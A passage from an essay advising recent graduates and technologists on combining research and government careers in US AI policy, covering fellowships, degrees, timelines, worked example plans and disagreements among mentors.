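She will have strong competition. Newhouse reported that lawmakers want former agency staff, and Representative Moran's advertisement for an AI fellow asks for expertise in AI, policy research or national security. This evidence comes from outside the network of AI safety organisations, yet it supports MATS's view that government experience is valuable. A 23-year-old may therefore compete with people who spent ten years at the agencies that Congress wants to question.

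Five TechCongress fellows became permanent staff at the end of 2025, and their roles give an idea of the jobs that exist. One advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and permits for data centres. Another works on technology exports for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and a third covers AI and cybersecurity for a Senate committee. The other two became legislative assistants in House members' offices, where technology is only part of the work, and one of them also handles labour, trade and consumer protection. Even a technologist who wants to stay in the House may have to take on subjects unrelated to AI.

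Interest in AI specialists is growing, at least among the fellowships. AAAS placed six of its 2025–26 fellows in Congress as a special AI group, and its call for the following year, as reposted in Vanderbilt's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025), added a legislative cohort in AI. Those fellows will still be serving in January, so some offices will start the new Congress with an AI expert whose salary they don't pay. This helps the offices but may make them slower to hire their own AI expert.

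The executive branch looks harder to enter than it did two years ago. AAAS's *Program History* lists 281 fellows in the 2024–25 class, nearly twice as many as in the next one. The numbers can shift in the first months of a fellowship year while people wait for security clearances, but they are unlikely to change by that much. The president also ended the Presidential Management Fellows program during this period. Horizon now runs a faster program, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, to place people in executive offices, but it is for professionals who already have government or policy experience.

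Employers may want newcomers with government experience, but it is hard to get. Horizon's junior fellows can only go to think tanks, and AAAS asks for a doctorate or years of engineering experience. TechCongress is more open to outsiders. Aleena Khan says many of its fellows have never worked in government, but they bring technical or professional experience from elsewhere. For a recent graduate without that background, the realistic choices this winter are an ordinary junior job in a congressional office, probably answering mail, or a research post with a supervisor who takes her along to meetings.

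## How mentors advise combining research and government work

Most mentors in Washington expect people to do both research and government work, and much of their advice is about the order. Taking a junior job in Congress or a research post therefore isn't a permanent choice between the two.

In the summer of 2021, about a dozen US policy professionals gave a series of career talks that drew more than 500 sign-ups. They suggested that students intern in Washington and then spend one or two years in Congress or at a think tank. Students would then get a policy master's or a law degree, and use a fellowship or a contact from an earlier job to move into a better post, often in the executive branch. Nobody recorded the talks, so the only record is an organiser's notes. Several speakers also warned against detailed long-term plans, because the best openings are hard to foresee. Their sequence is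 best treated as a default for people with no strong reason to do something else.

### Advice for each stage

*Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy*, which draws on input from about 20 policy professionals, puts an internship in Washington first. It recommends college programmes that send students there in autumn or spring, when fewer people compete for places. During term, students can work as research assistants, ideally for a professor who has worked in Washington policymaking, though many political scientists have not. Working for such a professor gives students some training in both research and policy before they have to choose between them.

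In *How to make the most of your summer in DC*, Gordon (2026) advises interns to decide early what job they want next and to produce one or two pieces of writing that resemble the work in that job. Gordon also advises them to spend their time on one-to-one conversations, joking that each is worth about 14 chats at a large event. This is sensible because someone who has talked to an intern for half an hour is more likely to pass on news of a vacancy.

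Mentors most often advise recent graduates to work before going back to university. 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* suggests one to three years of work, because many people drift into graduate school with little idea of what they want to work on. Alston and Morehouse, writing from outside the AI safety network, say in *Degrees for a Policy Career* that the worst reason to go to law school is wanting to do policy and not knowing what to do next.

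People who already have an advanced degree should usually apply for a placement fellowship. Horizon wants applicants who know a technology well, but Binghamton University notes that they need no policy experience and can show their knowledge through research, coursework or serious self-study. Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon thinks many academics wait too long to apply. In *Launchpad*, he describes people who want to know the full answer to China policy before they look for a job in it. He would prefer them to be "consciously incompetent", aware of the gaps in their knowledge and able to find someone to fill them.

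Todd Moss, a former State Department official, takes a similar view in his interview with the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He works on nuclear power without knowing any nuclear engineering, because he can ask people who do. Dean Ball's advice to arrive at the White House with nearly finished ideas seems to conflict with this, but the two jobs are different. Ball had to write a national plan within weeks, while a new fellow in a Senate office mostly has to find the right expert before a hearing.

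Mentors tell mid-career technologists to pick a narrow subject and start writing about it. TechCongress' *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?* (2025) recommends setting aside time every week to read new reports and hearings. Parsons' *A Career in Technology Policy* (2026) says technology policy advisers need to understand the systems involved better than general policy analysts do, and should practise defending ideas to non-specialists.

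Neil Chilson, the former Federal Trade Commission technologist, worries more about engineers' assumptions, telling *Launchpad* that they often expect a law to work like code. His think tank built a website, redteam.law, where anyone can upload an AI bill and see how an ambitious attorney general or a profit-seeking executive might exploit it. An engineer could test her own proposal there before showing it to an official.

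Senior technologists can also become program managers at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), an option beginners don't have. DARPA's roughly 100 program managers direct about $4.3 billion of research by universities and companies. Most hold doctorates, but one current manager has only a bachelor's degree in mathematics and co-founded an AI company. The job suits someone who thinks better safety tests are mainly a research problem much more than someone who wants to write the rules that require them.

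### Reasons for the order

Newcomers don't know whether they'll like policy work, so they should find out with as little commitment as possible. The Horizon Institute for Public Service sorts tests of fit into those that take hours or days, weeks or months, and longer. A graduate might watch a committee hearing and summarise it on one page, then spend a month on a short memo, and only then move to Washington for an internship. Someone considering a doctorate can read a few articles in the field's top journal and ask herself whether she would want to write one.

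Steps that are hard to reverse should wait until there is some evidence that they're worthwhile. A doctorate takes years, law school can leave large debts, and someone who takes a partisan job keeps the party label after leaving it. Some small acts are also hard to undo, such as donating to a candidate. Using marijuana, even where state law allows it, can delay a security clearance, which can already take more than a year.

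People should get a graduate degree before joining the executive branch, because agencies and think tanks care more about formal credentials than congressional offices do, according to 80,000 Hours. Someone who joins an agency with only a bachelor's degree may start near the bottom and face slow promotion. One speaker in 2021 advised people to "max out" their credentials first. People can start in Congress without a graduate degree, though having one helps later. Another speaker guessed that about 60 percent of senior staff in members' offices and 80 percent on committees had one.

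Students can often keep a policy job or an internship while doing a master's in Washington, because universities there often hold classes in the evening. Admission is easier than for many academic degrees, with top policy schools typically accepting between 15 and 50 percent of applicants.

Many political appointees also move into research when their party loses the White House. 80,000 Hours says that people who spend most of their careers in government often work at think tanks or contractors such as RAND while the other party is in power. One of the 2021 speakers didn't consider think tank work a career in itself, because people so often alternate it with government. Civil servants can usually stay in their jobs when the administration changes, but appointees all lose theirs at once and apply to the same think tanks. Those who have kept in touch with researchers while in office will have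 an easier time finding a position than those who first contact them in January 2029.

### Three people who did both

Moss worked at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, before joining the State Department, where he was a deputy assistant secretary at 37. At the think tank, he and his colleagues relied on statistical comparisons of economic growth across countries, but nobody in government ever showed him one. After returning to think tank work, he stopped producing them, and he now spends much of his time putting other people's research into a form officials can use. Working in government changed how he wrote and also which questions he asked, because he found that officials ignore research that doesn't address something already on their minds.

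Chilson was a software engineer before law school, then became chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, and now leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank. He got his degrees before the senior agency job, as the mentors recommend. He says combining engineering and law gave him opportunities because it was unusual when he was starting out in policy. It is probably more common now, so someone who followed his path would benefit less.

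Jason Matheny combined research and government work in a different order. He ran a government research agency before he founded CSET, and he returned to government soon after CSET published much of its best-known research on chips.

All three reached senior posts, which is why people interview and write about them. Their careers show that moving back and forth is possible, and Moss's account is good evidence that it can improve research. But a 23-year-old can't learn from these three careers how often such moves go wrong, or whether someone with less standing could get back in so easily.

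### What changes if the main decisions come soon

In November 2025, 80,000 Hours published advice for people who expect the most important AI policy decisions within three to five years. It suggested fellowships or congressional jobs that quickly put people where policy is made, and short or part-time master's degrees instead of long law degrees and doctorates. It repeated the warning about doctorates in *Many AI policy careers won't matter* in February 2026.

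This advice differs less from the 2021 advice than it first appears. The earlier speakers already thought a US doctorate usually took too long, and both sets of advice tell beginners to take a useful first job even if it is unrelated to AI. The bigger change is about law school. A speaker with experience in Congress had rated it above a policy master's, but anyone who expects decisions about AI to come early now has a reason to skip it.

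Chilson goes further and thinks newcomers to AI can specialize in one subject straight away, because the technology changes so fast that nobody stays an expert for long. In most other fields, he might tell people to start broad.

Some of the old advice is also out of date. 80,000 Hours gives the Presidential Management Fellows program as an example of what a good master's can lead to. The president has since ended the program, so the route from a master's into an agency is less direct than the guide suggests.

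Three to five years from now is December 2029 to December 2031. The table shows when someone would finish each of the usual options, assuming that fellows apply next summer and start in January 2028, and that everyone else enrols in autumn 2027.

| Option | Usual length | Finishes | Compared with December 2029 to December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement fellowship | 1 year | January 2029 | Before |
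| Policy master's | 2 years | Mid-2029 | Just before |
| Law degree | 3 years | Mid-2030 | During |
| British doctorate | About 3 years | Autumn 2030 | During |
| US doctorate | 5 years | Mid-2032 | After |

For someone who accepted the estimate when 80,000 Hours published it, the count starts in November 2025 instead, so the decisions would fall between late 2028 and late 2030. Even a two-year master's would end partway through that period.

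Few people are that sure of the dates, so it helps to try a wider range. Suppose the important decisions are spread evenly over the ten years from 2027 to 2036. A master's student who finishes in mid-2029 has seven and a half of those years left, and a doctoral student who finishes in mid-2032 has four and a half. To make up the difference, the doctorate would have to make the student about two-thirds more useful per year. If the decisions are spread over 20 years instead, it would only have to make the student about a fifth more useful, which seems quite possible for someone going into research.

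The calculation undervalues doctorates because it assigns no value to the years of study. A doctoral student can publish on chip exports or brief a committee before finishing. In *The Big Hairy PhD Question* (War on the Rocks, 2018), a policy professional describes doing a doctorate while continuing to work, which was expensive and took more time than anything else the writer had done. The calculation also leaves out what the person could have learned in a job.

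Even for people who expect short timelines, 80,000 Hours recommends building some career capital, unless they are confident that AI able to do most human work will probably arrive by 2027. It also says that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. That guidance is a year old and 2027 is a few weeks away, so a reader who held that view would have to take whatever relevant job was open. Even a fellowship would be slow, since nobody who applies next summer will be in an office before 2028.

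### Three invented plans

A US graduate without research experience finished a history degree in May 2026 and wants to work on AI, but she has never had a policy job and isn't sure she would like one. Her first step, by the end of January 2027, is to summarise two hearings and write a two-page memo on a bill. If she can stand doing that for a month, she applies to every congressional office from her home state and to about ten research assistant posts. She takes the first reasonable offer, after asking who will read her drafts.

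If she has no offer by May, she tries her state legislature. 80,000 Hours says state jobs are generally less competitive and often give people responsibility sooner. In August she also applies for Horizon's junior fellowship, which would give her at least six months at a think tank.

Her review date is December 1, 2027. If she is working in Congress and the best part of her week is the background research, she should look for a think tank job. If she has spent ten months answering phones and nobody has corrected one of her drafts, she should change offices, since the problem may be the office rather than Congress. An offer to take over technology issues would be a good reason to stay.

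She can wait until autumn 2028 to decide whether to do a master's. House members face an election that November, so she may need a new job anyway. If she enrols full-time in 2029, she will finish in 2031, which is late if she expects the main decisions by then. In that case, she should do the degree only if the jobs she wants require it, and preferably in the evenings.

**A machine-learning PhD student**, a US citizen, expects to defend his thesis in May 2027 and has published on testing models. 80,000 Hours is sceptical of doctorates for policy work but makes an exception for people who have already started one, and he has five months left, so he should finish. His first step is to write a two-page memo by the end of February on how long it takes to test whether a model can break into computer systems. He then shows it to one congressional aide and one person who has run such tests for a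 government.

He applies to TechCongress in June and to Horizon in August, assuming both keep roughly to this year's deadlines. In the previous cycle, most offers were due by the end of November, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, so his review date is also early December 2027. Until then he could work for an AI company, where, as Brundage points out, he would see the newest systems up close. However, some people may then regard him as less neutral.

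If a fellowship accepts him, he goes. If none does but the aide found his memo useful, he should apply directly to think tanks and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation rather than start another degree. If he hated cutting his work down to two pages and nobody could use the result, technical research is probably the better career for him.

He needs another review halfway through any placement. A speaker in 2021 warned that even world experts rarely use their expertise in government unless they work in a lab or on a subject that comes up often. If he goes six months without a question that needs his training, he could move to an agency that tests models or to a contractor that supports DARPA's programs. Working for such a contractor is a common way to become a program manager.

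A German student in Washington is on a student visa and finishes her policy master's in May 2027. Her first step is to see an immigration lawyer in January, before she applies for anything, because immigration rules determine which jobs she can take and for how long.

Think tanks are her best prospect. The organisers of an earlier *Technology policy fellowship* accepted non-citizens who didn't need a visa sponsor, and thought a green card holder should be able to work at any think tank. They understood that Congress could legally hire permanent residents and even some people on temporary visas, though individual offices might prefer citizens. They also understood that executive offices were generally hesitant to hire non-citizens. She doesn't have a green card, so she needs an employer willing to sponsor her. Harvard Law School's *International Student Guide Public Interest Hiring for Noncitizens*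 tells the school's graduates that citizens and permanent residents have a large advantage in public interest jobs because they don't need sponsorship. She should ask each think tank whether it has sponsored anyone before she applies.

Her review should come at least six months before her permission to work runs out, so by November 1, 2027 if the lawyer says she can work until May 2028. A written promise of sponsorship or a green card through marriage would justify staying, but encouragement from a manager who hasn't asked the finance department would not.

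Even if everything goes well, it can take more than a decade to go from a student visa to citizenship, so most executive branch jobs will be closed to her until the late 2030s. If she expects the main decisions within five years, she should assume she won't get such a job in time. Her choice is between a US think tank and a government job in Europe. She can keep both options open by writing about a topic that matters in both places, such as how the EU's code of practice treats American developers.

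### Where a government job is for life

A newcomer who goes back to Germany can't follow the American advice to try government for a few years and then return to research. German civil service careers are meant to last a lifetime, and few people move between ministries and think tanks. Moves between AI companies and policy jobs also tend to attract more suspicion in continental Europe than in the United States.

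Joining a ministry is therefore one of the hard-to-reverse steps that should come late. It makes sense to do the research and the degrees first, particularly since some German civil service posts require a relevant graduate degree and think tanks in continental Europe often want a doctorate. A doctorate may be worth having in Berlin even if it would seem a waste of time in Washington. Internships also matter more there, because they may be the only chance to find out what a ministry is like before committing to it. Contacts matter less, since admission follows a standard procedure.

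Someone who hopes to work on European foreign policy should probably start in a national ministry. Governments lend staff to the EU's diplomatic service, and its top posts tend to go to people from national governments. Most of this advice comes from Europeans who were planning their own careers several years ago, and the rules vary by country, so a newcomer should check it with someone at the ministry they are considering.

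A reader of University Affairs' *From PhD to policy leader* commented that outsiders find it very hard to enter Canada's federal government except through two programmes for people with doctorates. The article's author replied that one of them takes only a handful of people a year from thousands of eligible applicants. If both are right, a Canadian has a better reason than an American to get a doctorate, but can't count on it to lead to a government job. In Britain, graduates can also enter government through the Fast Stream.

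Americans may also underestimate how unusual their system is. Moss says that people in their twenties can get influential posts in the US government but in almost no others. When he was a deputy assistant secretary, nearly all his African counterparts were about 30 years older. In a country where influential posts go to older people, three years in a junior government job might teach someone a lot but give them no influence over decisions.

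### Where mentors disagree

Mentors disagree most about doctorates. The writer in War on the Rocks who did one while working thinks that, other things being equal, everyone capable of it should, because it changed how the writer thinks. Another War on the Rocks article calls the doctorate a degree for developing researchers and says people set on government careers may do better to spend those years climbing the ranks. The second view seems right for most government jobs, given how long a doctorate takes, but the first is more persuasive for someone who wants to do research anyway and can find a programme that allows outside work.

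Mentors disagree about writing in public. 80,000 Hours tells newcomers to write online about AI policy so that people in the field come across them, and Brundage gives similar advice. But an experienced speaker in 2021 thought people considering government should usually keep a low profile online, since an old post can harm a reputation or slow a security clearance. Parsons suggests using a pseudonym and revealing it only to chosen people. The writer loses some visibility but still gets practice and has something to show an employer. A newcomer who wants a think tank job can hardly avoid publishing. Someone who hopes to become a political appointee would be wise to write about subjects such as model testing and avoid giving opinions of the president.

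They also differ on how soon to specialise. *Advice for undergraduates* tells most students to build general experience, though it says specialising early can give a strong researcher an advantage. Chilson prefers specialising from the start. The disagreement may be partly about different jobs, since a staff assistant in Congress can't choose her subjects, while a junior researcher usually can.

How much a famous university helps depends on who is hiring. Moss has applicants answer three questions and reads the answers without seeing names or CVs, because he thinks he hires worse when he favours well-known schools. By contrast, 80,000 Hours reports that 41 percent of mid-level and senior staff in the Biden White House had Ivy League degrees. The figure was 21 percent in Donald Trump's first term.

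Much of this advice matches the career of the person giving it. The writer who recommends doctorates has one, and Gordon, who thinks an internship can lead to a policy job, was recently a congressional intern. Moss, who values people who can write a private memo, runs a think tank that tries to influence officials quietly. Brundage warns readers that his jobs have probably biased him. He encourages most people to try several sectors, as he did, though he says some people belong in one permanently.

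Zwetsloot is a partial exception because he did a doctorate in political science and now tells academics to leave sooner. But he works for Horizon, which exists to bring technical experts into government and needs them to apply. 80,000 Hours also has a reason to want more people in AI policy, and its main funder supports many of the organisations it recommends.

Each guide draws on conversations with between one and three dozen policy professionals, mostly in Washington, and some of the same people may have contributed to more than one guide. All of them stayed in policy long enough to be asked for advice. People who spent two years in Congress, started a master's and then left policy for a job at a bank might view that sequence differently, but none of the guides seems to have consulted them.
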